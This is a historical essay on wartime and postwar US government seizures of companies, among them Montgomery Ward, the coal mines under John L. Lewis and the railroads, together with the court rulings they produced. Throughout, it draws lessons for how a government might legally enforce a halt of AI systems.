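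The first company the War Department seized in this period was North American Aviation in Inglewood, California, which built almost a fifth of the country's military aircraft. The local auto workers' union struck for higher wages on June 5, 1941, while federal mediators were still hearing the dispute, according to Laurie and Cole's *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders 1877-1945* (1997), the Army's official history of the subject. The national union had not approved the strike, and rumors of Communist involvement alarmed the public. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the seizure on June 9, after police lost control of the crowd at the gates. About 2,500 soldiers arrived and cleared the pickets within half an hour, and by noon 1,200 employees were back at work.

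No statute covered Roosevelt's case. Laws of 1916 and 1940 let the president take over a plant whose management refused to fill government orders, but North American's managers wanted to fill them and its workers were on strike. Roosevelt relied on his powers as commander in chief, although the country was not yet at war. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, defended the seizure as an exercise of the president's own authority. Waxman and Weitzman (2020) note in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* that Jackson's views on presidential power at the time resembled the very broad views his successor, Francis Biddle, set out in 1944. Jackson later voted against President Truman as a Supreme Court justice in the steel case.

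The company had little reason to challenge Jackson's argument in court. It had already announced that it would reopen the plant on June 9 with whoever was willing to work, and the Army left its managers in place. Roosevelt ended the seizure on July 2.

### The War Labor Disputes Act

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, leaders of labor and industry agreed to have no strikes or lockouts for the rest of the war. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board, with equal numbers of members from unions, employers and the public, to settle disputes instead. Its decisions were not legally binding. When about half a million coal miners walked out in the spring of 1943, Congress responded with the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith–Connally Act. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on June 25, warning that it would stimulate labor unrest, and Congress overrode him the same day, according to the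 National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

The act let the president take over "any plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles the war effort required or could use. The president could now seize a plant even if its owner had not broken a government contract or had never had one. Before seizing a plant, the president had to investigate and then proclaim that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted its operation, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the plant operating.

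Congress also made it a crime to interfere with the operation of a seized plant. It had strike leaders in mind, but Laurie and Cole point out that the provision would have applied equally to obstructive executives. Workers kept the terms of employment in effect when the government took over, so they could not count on a seizure to get a raise. The agency running the plant could ask the Board to change those terms, with or without the company's agreement.

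The act would have been useless for closing a dangerous plant, because all its conditions were written for plants the government wanted to keep running. Congress let the act expire after the war.

Six weeks after the act passed, Roosevelt issued an executive order that gave the government a milder way to enforce the Board's rulings. It could withhold materials and contracts from defiant companies and deny draft deferments to defiant workers. Officials seldom used these sanctions, because cutting off a large contractor would have stopped the production they were trying to protect and hurt innocent employees. Lost production would not be an objection to using such sanctions to halt AI systems, since stopping the activity is the purpose, unless the armed forces also depended on the developer.

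### How an ordinary seizure went

Laurie and Cole count 64 wartime seizures of plants, railroads and city transit systems, which is close to Hanna's total. The War Department carried out 29 of them, affecting two million workers, and only four came before the 1943 act. By the summer of 1945, federal agencies were seizing about one war plant a week. According to the Independent Institute, President Harry Truman seized 28 industrial properties, including some entire industries, in labor disputes between April 1945 and August 1946.

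Seizures were rare compared with the number of disputes. Between January 1942 and October 1944 the Board and its branches handled about 362,000 disputes and voluntary wage cases and referred only 31 disputes to the president. The possibility of a seizure probably made the Board's advice easier to accept, though the no-strike agreement and the war itself must also have helped.

The Army developed a routine for seizing plants and put it in a confidential manual in October 1943. A small team of officers, with specialists in law, finance and labor relations, traveled to the plant a day before the seizure. After the White House announced the seizure, the team leader visited the company's top officials, showed them the documents and asked them to sign a contract to keep operating the business. Other officers raised the American flag and posted notices of possession. If the managers agreed, they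 went on running the company, and the seizure was close to a formality.

Seizure could be harder on the workers. Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967), quoted by Laurie and Cole, describes the government withholding raises, imposing work rules and putting strike leaders on trial.

The government's brief seizure of the railroads in December 1943 left the companies' own presidents in charge, which shows that cooperative owners had little to fear. The owner of Philadelphia's transit system also cooperated when the government seized it in August 1944, but the employees resisted the seizure.

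A federal commission had ordered the Philadelphia Transit Company to let Black employees train as vehicle operators, and the company had agreed. On August 1, 1944, white employees struck to stop the promotion of eight Black colleagues. About 300,000 war workers could not get to work on the first day, according to Temple University's *The Philadelphia Transit Strike of 1944*. Major General Philip Hayes took over the system on August 3, but most of the strikers stayed out, demanding a written guarantee that the company would not hire Black operators.

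On August 5 Hayes put 6,000 combat troops, who had been waiting to go overseas, in the car barns and on the vehicles. He threatened the strike leaders with prosecution under the War Labor Disputes Act, sent for 2,000 more soldiers and had some of his men learn to drive the trolleys. The authorities arrested four leaders the next day. On August 7, 98 percent of the employees reported for work. Later reports suggested that most of them returned because they feared being drafted and losing their jobs, and that patriotism had little to do with their decision. This was the only seizure after 1943 in which the War Department used combat troops.

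A government that halted AI systems could still prosecute people who defied it, but it could not rely on fear of the draft, as the government could during the Second World War.

### Two companies with defiant managers

The Army had already dealt with hostile management at two small manufacturers. In October 1941 it seized Air Associates, a New Jersey maker of aircraft parts whose president, Leroy Hill, refused to take back employees dismissed in a dispute with their union. Army officials decided that Hill and his vice president were causing the trouble and pressed the board of directors to remove them, which it did within three weeks. Hill attacked the Army in the press, but the government returned the company, under new executives, before the end of the year.

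The board of S. A. Woods, a Boston munitions maker with about 1,000 employees, could not push out the company's owner because he was the main stockholder. After seizing the company in August 1942, the War Department canceled its contracts, condemned the property and brought in a Texas firm to run the plant. That solved the labor problem, but the government did not return the property until August 31, 1945, making this the longest seizure of the war. Montgomery Ward was a far larger company than either of these, and Avery did not intend to leave.

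### Avery refuses the Board

In 1944 Montgomery Ward was the second-largest mail-order business in the country. It had more than 600 stores, about 70,000 employees and annual sales of $596 million, according to *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling on the second seizure. Farmers bought machinery and spare parts from it. Its three factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold.

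Avery detested unions. In 1942 the Board ordered him to accept a contract for his Chicago workers that included arbitration of grievances and some protection for the union's membership. He said he would comply only if the president personally told him to. Roosevelt did, and Avery signed for one year, under protest. When the contract ran out in December 1943, he would not renew it, saying that the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board told him to extend it while officials checked whether this was true, and he refused.

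The union struck on April 12, 1944, and 5,500 people stopped work. Roosevelt telegraphed both sides on April 23, asking them to follow the Board's order until the workers could vote. The union went back to work, but Avery still refused. On April 25 Roosevelt directed the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's Chicago properties. Since the strikers had already agreed to return, the seizure served more to enforce the Board's authority than to restart the business.

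The legal basis for the seizure was weak. Biddle had advised Roosevelt that the War Labor Disputes Act covered the company because the wartime economy needed its goods and because it had called itself essential whenever it applied for scarce materials, but he did not examine the act's wording. He added that the president's constitutional powers alone were enough to prevent labor disturbances that seriously threatened the war. In his order, Roosevelt cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" without naming a statute. In May he seized an Illinois factory where the company made aircraft parts, and that order, in the American Presidency Project's collection, did cite the seizure statute. Government lawyers may well have recognized that the statute fitted a factory better than a store.

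### The chairman in the chair

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had pleaded with Roosevelt not to use soldiers as store clerks. On April 26 a Commerce Department official and a government lawyer went to Avery's office, where a marshal, eight deputies and more than forty soldiers later joined them. Avery would not give way. The next morning he came to his office, found Biddle there and refused to leave his chair. Biddle ordered the soldiers to remove him, and two of them carried him out of the building with his arms folded. Newspapers across the country put a photograph of the removal on their front pages.

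Work in the building continued much as before. *Time* reported that FBI agents patrolled it and that a junior executive who tore down a government notice was jailed immediately.

The photograph made Avery, a rich man of about seventy who had defied the government in wartime, look like the government's victim. The Detroit Times called the seizure high-handed and close to dictatorship, and German radio used it as propaganda. In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans said the seizure had been a mistake. The House of Representatives appointed a select committee to investigate, and a Senate subcommittee later issued a scathing report. Much of the anger in Congress was about Biddle's claims for presidential power, and one senator from Roosevelt's own party asked whether Biddle wanted to be an American Himmler.

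The government returned the properties on May 9, less than two weeks after soldiers removed Avery. The workers voted that day, and the union won a substantial majority, so officials could say they had settled the dispute. Waxman and Weitzman think the public's reaction mattered too, since Roosevelt faced an election that year. They also note that the seizure had not worked very well, because Avery could still run most of the company by telephone. A federal judge in Chicago was considering whether to order Avery not to interfere, but the case ended when the government gave up possession.

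An AI company's executives would need their offices even less. Engineers can start and stop computations remotely, so soldiers at a company's headquarters would achieve little unless officials also controlled the accounts and passwords used to access the machines.

### The second seizure

After the vote, Avery was still unwilling to accept the union contract. The company also refused the Board's orders in Detroit, Denver, St. Paul and several other places. On December 9, 1944, its Detroit employees struck, and 200 other union locals promised to support them. Detroit had many war plants, which gave Roosevelt a stronger case for seizure than he had had in April. On December 27 he ordered the Army to take over the company's properties in nine cities, from Jamaica, New York, to Portland, Oregon. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, he said that he could condone neither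 strikes by workers against employers nor strikes "by employers against their Government."

This time the Army let Avery stay in his office but took over his work. Time's *The Army's Here Again* describes General Byron, the officer in charge, and his staff using a pay telephone down the hall for a day while technicians installed a switchboard. Byron turned the company auditorium into an office. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so his officers searched for them and found them. Avery told reporters that he was still running the company, but by the end of the week he had nothing to do except talk to his lawyers.

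In a statement that The Bend Bulletin (1945) printed on January 2, Byron said that other company representatives besides Avery had refused to do business under his direction. He therefore had to put his own people, including officers with long experience in retailing, into every seized property. They were to replace anyone who disobeyed them, handle the money and examine the payrolls. He also asked the Justice Department to take action, including an FBI investigation.

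Art Preis, a Trotskyist journalist, attacked the seizure from the left. In a January 1945 article, he argued that the administration was using an unpopular employer to establish a power it would then turn against strikers. He had some grounds for suspicion after what had happened at North American Aviation, but at Montgomery Ward the Army put into effect the contract terms the union wanted.

### Whether a store produces anything

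The government went to court on the day the Army took possession. It asked the court to declare the seizure lawful and to forbid the company to interfere. The outcome depended on whether a business that sold goods was equipped for their "production".

On January 27, 1945, Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government's seizure of Montgomery Ward in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* He consulted several dictionaries and found none that defined production to include distribution. He reasoned that Congress could have authorized the seizure of every business useful to the war, but had covered only those equipped to make or extract something. The company had three factories, but Roosevelt's order did not include them, so they did not help the government's case.

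Sullivan also rejected the argument from the president's constitutional powers. He accepted that a president could seize property when the danger was immediate and Congress could not act in time, citing the 1943 coal seizure as an example. But he reasoned that the armed forces were well supplied, the stores were far from any fighting, and the possibility that a labor dispute would some day interrupt deliveries did not justify a seizure. He reached this conclusion with evident reluctance and suspended his judgment during the appeal, so the Army stayed in control of the company.

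The Seventh Circuit reversed him by two votes to one. Judge Evan Evans, writing for the majority, found a broader definition in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal law on wages and hours, where "produced" includes "handled" and workers who transport goods count as producing them. The War Labor Disputes Act mentioned the 1938 law, so Evans thought the word should mean the same in both. He added that courts should read wartime statutes generously, and that "production" had to cover something that "manufacture" did not. He could also point to more than 35,000 applications for scarce goods in which the company had said it needed them for the war effort.

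The last of these points is embarrassing for Avery but is little evidence of what Congress meant. The argument from the 1938 law is also weaker than it looks, because Congress mentioned that law in the section telling the Board which rules to follow in deciding wages, not in the section on seizures. Evans also said that children who collected waste paper and people who sold war bonds were engaged in production. On that reading, the word "production" excluded almost nobody, and it is hard to see why Congress would have listed plants and mines. Judge Sparks dissented, agreeing with Sullivan.

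The threat to the Board seems to have swayed the majority. The Board's chairman had warned that the system for settling wartime disputes could not survive if a company this large successfully defied it. Evans decided the case on the statute, so he left the constitutional question open.

The Supreme Court never decided whether the seizure was lawful. The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before it filed its response to the company's appeal. On November 5 the Court agreed to take the case, set aside the Seventh Circuit's judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit as moot, meaning there was no longer anything to decide. Waxman and Weitzman believe the government would probably have won on the statute, but the Seventh Circuit's ruling in its favor is not a precedent.

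If officials based an order to halt AI systems on a statute written for factories or telephone lines, lawyers would fight over it in much the same way. The Montgomery Ward case suggests that judges may read such a statute very broadly during a world war. But the government needed the war to persuade even two of the four judges, and the company was asking to stay out of a labor settlement, whereas an AI developer would be asking to continue something that officials considered dangerous.

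### What resistance cost

The government had needed soldiers at North American Aviation for a few weeks, but no managers. At Montgomery Ward it needed substitute managers in nine cities for almost ten months to buy stock, pay suppliers and issue wages to individual employees. The financial paperwork alone fills about 22 feet of shelving, according to a records schedule at the National Archives (1984).

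Officials halting an AI company would need to know which computers were running which models and whether anyone had moved a copy elsewhere, even though they would not have to run the company. Byron's officers could find ledgers by searching the building, but encrypted files are much harder to read without help from somebody who has the keys. The cooperation of a few engineers might therefore matter more than the chairman's.

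The Army's efforts had little lasting effect on the company. Avery canceled the union terms as soon as he regained control, and Time's *Experiment Querulous* called the seizure "fumbling" and "inept". He also purged managers who had worked with the government, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Employees of an AI company would run the same risk by helping officials enforce a temporary halt, unless Congress protected them from dismissal afterward.

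## The coal mine seizures and the 1947 contempt ruling

At Montgomery Ward, the Army could replace managers who refused to cooperate. In the coal mines, the workers refused to work, and the government could not replace half a million skilled miners. It got them back to work in 1943 by settling with them over pay, and in 1946 by taking their union to court.

### Two seizures in 1943

The United Mine Workers' contract with the mine operators was due to run out on April 1, 1943. The union wanted a raise, a guaranteed work week, double pay on Sundays and pay for time spent traveling underground to the coal. Its president, John L. Lewis, told President Franklin Roosevelt that labor's wartime no-strike pledge did not bind his members, according to Hancock's *You Can’t Dig Coal With Bayonets*. The operators rejected a compromise, and the union refused to let the National War Labor Board arbitrate.

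On May 1 Roosevelt ordered Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, to take over the mines. Ickes telegraphed 4,300 soft coal operators and 450 hard coal operators, telling them to continue production as "operating managers for the United States". Full production resumed on May 4, while the Board was still considering the miners' demands. On May 25 it rejected most of them, and the miners began striking again, on and off, in the government-held mines.

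Roosevelt's threats were poorly suited to getting coal mined. He threatened to send troops, and the miners replied that you can't dig coal with bayonets. After the third stoppage, in June, he revealed in his *Statement on the End of the Coal Strike* (1943) that officials had been preparing to draft the strikers. The draft law excluded men over 45, so he planned to ask Congress to raise the limit to 65 for noncombat service. But the country was short of miners as well as soldiers, and Ickes was asking the manpower authorities to bring hard coal miners back from the armed forces.

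By the end of August, 27 miners had pleaded no contest to instigating strikes in seized mines, a crime under the new War Labor Disputes Act, and received suspended sentences with three years' probation. This was a mild outcome for a stoppage by hundreds of thousands of men, and it did not prevent another strike.

The government gave up possession in October, strikes broke out again, and Roosevelt ordered a second seizure on November 1. This time he authorized Ickes to negotiate a contract with the union, as he explained in his *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines* (1943). The Board had proposed $54 for a six-day week of 51 hours, including travel underground. Miners were then earning $45.50 for 42 hours at the coal face, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. Lewis objected that the proposal would cut hourly pay. The hourly rate would have fallen from about $1.08 to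 $1.06, but only because the new figure counted hours that miners had been spending underground without pay. Their weekly pay would have risen by about 19 percent for what was apparently the same week of work.

Ickes signed an interim agreement on November 3, and the miners went back to work under its terms. They had won higher wages and pay for travel time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the soft coal mines lost about 7.5 million days of work and 39 million tons of coal to stoppages during 1943.

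Seizure still contributed to the settlement because it let the miners bargain with someone other than the owners. The trade magazine Coal Age later concluded that the seizure had pushed the owners into accepting most of the union's demands. Much of the public's anger also fell on Lewis, whereas at Montgomery Ward it had fallen on the government. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018) argues that the episode showed how little patience even Roosevelt's pro-labor coalition had with a union that acted outside strict limits.

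The miners were able to defeat the first seizure by refusing to work because the government needed their labor. AI engineers could not defeat a halt this way, because a halt would require them to stop working.

### The Krug–Lewis agreement

About 400,000 soft coal miners struck again on April 1, 1946, according to National History Day's *1946 Coal Strikes*. They mainly wanted a health and welfare fund financed by a charge on every ton of coal. The fighting had ended, but the War Labor Disputes Act was still in force, and President Harry Truman used it to order another seizure of the mines on May 21. His Secretary of the Interior, Julius Krug, took possession the next day.

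Krug and Lewis signed a contract on May 29 that gave the miners a substantial raise, a safety code, a welfare and retirement fund, and a medical and hospital fund. The mine owners were not parties to it and had strongly opposed many of its terms. The government had accepted the role of employer, and the owners would have to accept or contest the contract's terms when they got their mines back.

The agreement covered "the period of Government possession" and kept the terms of the union's 1945 contract with the owners wherever it did not change them. An exit clause in the 1945 contract let either side call a conference on ten days' notice and, fifteen days after the conference began, end the contract on five days' notice. Lewis believed this clause still applied, but Krug's officials disagreed, because the new agreement was supposed to last as long as the government held the mines.

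On October 21 Lewis asked for a conference, and talks opened on November 1 with each side keeping its own reading of the contract. Krug suggested on November 13 that the union negotiate with the mine owners instead. Lewis refused, calling the owners "strangers" to the agreement. On November 15 he notified Krug that the contract would end at midnight on November 20, and sent copies of the letter to his members for their "official information". The miners by custom did not work without a contract, so he did not have to call a strike.

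### The restraining order and the walkout

The government sued the union and Lewis in the federal district court in Washington on November 18. It asked for a ruling that they could not end the contract on their own, and for a temporary restraining order to keep matters as they were until the court could hold a hearing. The judge granted the order immediately, without hearing from the union. It barred Lewis and the union from keeping the notice in effect or encouraging a strike.

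Miners began leaving work the same day, and by midnight on November 20 the mines that produced most of the country's soft coal were idle. The union did not ask the court to lift the order and did nothing until November 25, when its lawyers told the judge that he had no jurisdiction to issue it.

The judge rejected that argument and tried the union and Lewis for contempt (disobeying a court order), which is punishable by a fine or jail. The government called eight witnesses and the defense called none. The judge found them guilty on December 3, and the next day he fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. He also issued a preliminary injunction, which had similar terms to the earlier order but would last longer.

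Lewis told the miners on December 7 to return to work until midnight on March 31, 1947. He obeyed only part of the order, because he left the notice ending the contract in place. The court had suspended the fines while the union appealed, so the miners went back before anyone had paid. The coal shortage was quickly spreading to other industries, which may also have influenced Lewis. But the union's $3.5 million fine was probably important. It came to less than $9 per miner, but it fell on a single treasury, so the government did not have to find or punish 400,000 individuals.

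The government went to the Supreme Court without waiting for the court of appeals. Clark (1947), in *Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark*, told the justices on January 14 that they had taken the case directly because the public interest required an immediate decision. They ruled on March 6, less than four months after the government sued.

### Whether the judge could issue the order

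The union's main defense was the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. If the owners had still been running the mines, the act would almost certainly have blocked the order. In *United States v. Mine Workers* (1947), five Supreme Court justices held that the act did not apply because the government had become the miners' employer.

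Chief Justice Fred Vinson relied partly on an old rule that a general statute does not take away the government's rights unless Congress clearly says so. He also cited the House debates of 1932, in which Representative Fiorello LaGuardia, a sponsor of the bill, said he could not see how it would cover the United States. The union argued that federal control was mostly a fiction, since the companies' managers still ran the mines and the companies kept the earnings. Vinson answered that officials could remove those managers whenever they wanted. In his view, Congress had meant a seized mine to become a government facility as completely as if the government owned it.

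Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas agreed on narrower grounds. They wrote that if the government had only been pretending to run the mines, it would have been seeking an injunction on behalf of private employers, which the act would have forbidden.

Justice Felix Frankfurter thought Congress had already denied the government this kind of injunction. He read the Norris–LaGuardia Act as limiting what courts could do in labor disputes, whoever the parties were. Congress had passed it largely in response to injunctions the government had obtained against railroad strikers in 1894 and 1922. In 1943, while debating the War Labor Disputes Act, the Senate had voted down an amendment that would have let the attorney general seek such injunctions. Frankfurter complained that the majority was treating the defeated amendment as if it had passed.

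He seems to have had the better argument about what Congress intended. Vinson answered that the senators were speaking eleven years after the 1932 act, and that the House had never considered the point. But it was the 1943 act that authorized the seizure, so the Senate's refusal to include injunctions in it is hard to dismiss.

Justice Frank Murphy warned that the ruling would let a future government seize a business whose workers were about to strike, obtain an injunction on the theory that they were now federal employees, and return the business once the strike had collapsed. He thought the government had essentially just done this.

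### Obeying an order that may be invalid

The contempt convictions did not depend entirely on that 5–4 vote. Vinson wrote that the union would have been guilty of criminal contempt even if the Norris–LaGuardia Act had made the order invalid, because a person under a court order must obey it until a court reverses it and can challenge it only through the courts. Frankfurter and Justice Robert Jackson, who both believed the act had barred the order, agreed that the union should have obeyed it.

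They reasoned that a court needs time to decide whether it has jurisdiction, and needs to keep the situation from changing in the meantime. Vinson relied on *United States v. Shipp* (1906), which arose after the Supreme Court had stayed a prisoner's execution. He also described a 1943 case in which a federal appeals court set aside an injunction because the trial judge lacked jurisdiction, but upheld the punishment of someone who had violated the judge's earlier temporary order.

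The duty to obey has an exception for a court that plainly has no authority. Frankfurter wrote that people may ignore a court that is "obviously traveling outside its orbit", but the union's case fell far short of that exception. The justices had needed long arguments and briefs to decide whether the act applied, and had then split almost evenly.

Justice Wiley Rutledge, joined by Murphy, objected that making people obey an order while they appeal it could destroy the right they are trying to protect. Strikes depend on timing, so workers who have to stay on the job for months during an appeal may win the case after the strike has lost its purpose. He also pointed out that the order in *Shipp* had turned out to be valid, so the Court had not needed to decide there whether someone could be punished for disobeying an invalid one. Under his rule, a person who disobeyed an order would risk punishment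 if he was wrong about the law, but would go free if an appeals court agreed with him.

Rutledge's objection is strongest when obeying a court order does irreversible damage. An AI company could raise a similar objection, because it might lose customers and its lead over competitors if it halted for a few months during an appeal. But it would still have its model weights and computers afterwards, and most judges would probably be reluctant to let it keep running a system that the government called dangerous while they considered the case.

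The rule applies only to court orders. A company that ignored a federal department's directive would risk whatever penalties the relevant statute provided, but it would not be in contempt of court. To threaten contempt, the government would first have to persuade a judge to order the halt. In the coal case this took less than a day, because the judge acted on the government's filings alone.

The government would have the same duty if it lost. If a judge temporarily blocked a halt, officials would be expected to let the company resume work until a higher court reversed the order, even if they believed the danger was immediate. A government that relies on courts to enforce a halt therefore also has to plan for losing an early ruling.

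Contempt works best against a defendant that a court can identify and that has something to lose. The union had a headquarters, a treasury and a leader whose instructions its members followed, and a large AI company has much the same. Anonymous people running copied model weights lack these, and a judge might not know whom to name in the order.

### The fines

Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so a defendant cannot escape the penalty by complying later. Civil contempt is meant to compensate the other side or to make the defendant obey, and a defendant can avoid a coercive fine by obeying. Civil contempt also depends on the order being valid, and Vinson acknowledged that the Court would have had to reverse the civil part of the judgment if the Norris–LaGuardia Act had applied.

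The trial judge had tried civil and criminal contempt together and fined each defendant a single sum, without saying how much was for each. The Supreme Court accepted the combined trial because the union had known it faced a criminal charge and received the protections of a criminal trial. Justices Rutledge and Murphy thought combining them was unconstitutional because a defendant needs to know from the beginning which rules apply.

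The Court did separate the fines. It treated Lewis's $10,000 as purely criminal and left it unchanged. It found an unconditional fine of $3.5 million on the union excessive and divided it into two parts:

union's fine = $700,000 (criminal, payable in any event) + $2,800,000 (civil, payable only if the union still disobeyed)

The union could avoid the second part by unconditionally withdrawing Lewis's notice and telling its members it had done so, both within five days of the Court's formal mandate. It complied and therefore owed only the $700,000.

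Black and Douglas would have made all the fines conditional, including the one on Lewis. They believed that he and the union had acted in good faith on a difficult legal question, and that many lawyers would have given them the same advice. They also noted that the War Labor Disputes Act set a maximum penalty of a $5,000 fine and a year in prison for interfering with a seized mine. Rutledge thought this should have been the limit for contempt as well, but the union's unconditional fine was 140 times the maximum fine under the Act.

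| Question | For the government | Against | Did not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Norris–LaGuardia Act leave the judge free to issue the order? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Black, Douglas | Frankfurter, Jackson, Murphy, Rutledge | None |
| Did the union have to obey even if the order was invalid? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Frankfurter, Jackson | Murphy, Rutledge | Black, Douglas |
| Were unconditional fines of $10,000 and $700,000 proper? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Frankfurter, Jackson | Black, Douglas, Murphy, Rutledge | None |

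The conditional fine would suit an AI halt well. A court could set it higher than what a company would earn by continuing, and the company could avoid it by shutting the system down. Vinson wrote that a judge setting such a fine should consider the harm that continued defiance would cause and the defendant's resources. On both counts, a large AI developer could expect a much bigger fine than the miners' union faced. However, the court would need a reliable way to check that the system was off, whereas in 1947 it only had to see whether Lewis had withdrawn a letter.

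### The explosion at Centralia

On March 25, 1947, nineteen days after the ruling, an explosion killed 111 men in a federally controlled coal mine at Centralia, Illinois. Lewis held Krug personally responsible and called the miners out for a period of mourning.

The company's own managers had been running the mine, as they did almost everywhere under the seizure. But the government had agreed to a safety code in its contract with the union, and it could remove managers who disobeyed its instructions. It had also just persuaded the Supreme Court that its control of the mines was real, so officials could not easily argue that mine safety was the owners' responsibility.

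Federal control of the mines gave the government legal standing to stop a strike, but it also made the government responsible for conditions it had done little to change. An administration that formally seized an AI company and left the existing staff in charge would be in a similar position if one of the company's models then caused a disaster. Shutting down the models would reduce that risk, but officials would be blamed for any harm the shutdown caused, for example at a hospital that depended on them.

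Government operation lasted thirteen months, according to *Government and labor* (Brinley, 1967). The War Labor Disputes Act allowed the government to operate a seized mine for up to six months after hostilities ended. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the mines went back to their owners on June 30, 1947, when that period ended. Unlike the limit on federal control of the railroads after the First World War, this limit depended on a proclamation the president could make alone. The union's 1947 contract with the owners kept the safety code and the welfare funds, which were much of what Krug had conceded.

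### What the government owed the owners

The Pewee Coal Company ran a small mine in Tennessee that had lost money every year since it opened in 1941. During the first seizure, from May 1 to October 12, 1943, the mine lost another $36,128.96. The company sued for the whole amount, arguing that the government had taken its property and so had to bear the losses.

Very little had changed at the mine. Ickes's orders made each company's president the operating manager for the United States, and the orders for the later 1943 seizure treated him as having accepted unless he objected within ten days. Officials required Pewee to fly the flag, put up a notice and give its workers some extra benefits. Otherwise they generally let the president run the business as he saw fit, according to the Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, a later ruling on the company's other claims. Under the government's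 regulations, the government would neither receive a mine's earnings nor bear its liabilities unless an official specifically ordered otherwise.

All nine justices nevertheless agreed that this was a taking. Black (1951), in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co*, pointed to the flags, to the placards reading "United States Property!", and to the managers' agreement to act as the government's agents. The government had done this to convince owners, miners and the public that it really was taking possession, and he saw no reason to treat the seizure as a sham. The 1947 ruling also made the taking hard to deny when an owner sought compensation, because the government had won its injunction against the miners by insisting that the mines were government facilities.

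The justices disagreed much more about the amount. The Court of Claims had awarded Pewee only $2,241.26, the part of its loss that came mostly from wage increases ordered by the War Labor Board. Black and three others thought that anyone who takes over a business should bear all its losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the takeover. Justice Stanley Reed thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused, because otherwise it would have to cover the deficits of any failing railroad or mine it took over in an emergency. Burton and three others, including Vinson and Tom Clark, by then a justice, would have given Pewee nothing, because it had not shown that the government's possession had cost it anything.

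Reed's vote made a majority for the $2,241.26 award. Pewee had not appealed the rest of the decision, so it could not have recovered its full loss in any case. The Court of Claims then followed Reed's approach for the three later seizures. Pewee had lost $71,740.30 during them and received $4,145.48, the cost of the extra benefits for its workers, plus interest. The usual measure of compensation, a fair rent, did not help the company, because nobody would have rented an unprofitable mine during a strike.

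A nominal seizure of a struggling coal mine therefore cost the government little. Under the same test, seizing a profitable AI company to halt it could be very expensive, because the company would otherwise have kept earning money and the government would have caused nearly all of its lost profit. Officials would be more likely to avoid paying for that loss if they used a closure order like the one that shut the gold mines.

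## The steel seizure of 1952 and the end of general seizure power

President Harry Truman seized the railroads on May 17, 1946, four days before he ordered the seizure of the soft coal mines. Congress let the wartime seizure law expire the following year and declined to replace it. Truman still seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court made him return them.

### The railroad strike of 1946

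Eighteen of the twenty railroad unions had agreed to arbitrate their wage claims. The engineers' and trainmen's unions refused. They then rejected a federal board's recommendation that they accept the same raise as the others, and called a strike for May 18. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman said that seizure was "imperative for the protection of the rights of our citizens".

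Truman's seizure of the railroads delayed the strike by five days. The two union leaders, Alvanley Johnston and A. F. Whitney, were old political allies of his, and EBSCO reports that they agreed to the delay. Their members then went on strike even though the government formally controlled the railroads. On May 24, Truman announced that the Army would run the trains, according to History Matters.

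The next afternoon Truman asked Congress for emergency powers over strikers in industries the government had taken over. He proposed injunctions against union leaders, loss of seniority for workers who stayed out without good cause, and authority to draft strikers into the armed forces (Truman Library, 1946). Just after he asked for the draft power, the Secretary of the Senate told him in a note that the strike had ended on terms he had proposed. His negotiator had still been meeting Johnston and Whitney at a nearby hotel, according to the National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions*.

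The House passed the draft measure within hours of Truman's speech and the Senate killed it, according to *Harry Truman*, by the blogger potus-geeks. The strike ended before either vote, so the legislation could not have helped end it, though the threat of soldiers and the draft may have. Truman also lost labor support over the draft proposal. Time reported that his party's chairman wanted him to veto a bill restricting unions, partly to recover that support.

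### Taft–Hartley

The Congress that met in January 1947 had to decide what should replace the wartime seizure power. One proposed amendment would have let the president seize any industry in which a threatened stoppage endangered public health or security. The House rejected it by more than three to one, as Justice Felix Frankfurter recounted in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Senator Robert Taft feared that if seizure were always available, whichever side expected to do better under government control would stop bargaining. He was willing to consider a seizure law during an actual emergency, but only for that emergency.

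In June 1947 Congress passed the Labor Management Relations Act, known as the Taft–Hartley Act, over Truman's veto. The act lets the president appoint a board of inquiry if he believes that a strike or lockout across much of an industry would imperil national health or safety. After the board reports, the attorney general can ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop the strike. The parties then have 60 days to settle, followed by 20 days for a secret ballot on the employers' final offer. After that the injunction ends, the workers may strike, and the president reports to Congress with his recommendations.

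Congress could adapt this procedure to AI. A president would make a finding of danger, a board would examine it, and a judge could order the halt for a fixed period while Congress decided what to do. But if Congress had not acted by the end of the eighty days, the company could restart a dangerous system.

### The Army's railroads, 1950–1952

Taft–Hartley did not repeal the 1916 statute that President Woodrow Wilson had used to take over the railroads. Truman relied on it to do the same in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, when the trainmen and conductors threatened a nationwide strike. The statute applied only "in time of war", but the Second World War had not formally ended.

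Truman put the Army in charge of the railroads, and it kept control for nearly twenty-one months, until May 1952. The companies' own managers continued to run the trains. Federal control on these terms could last a long time because it changed little for the owners.

### Wages, prices and the steel mills

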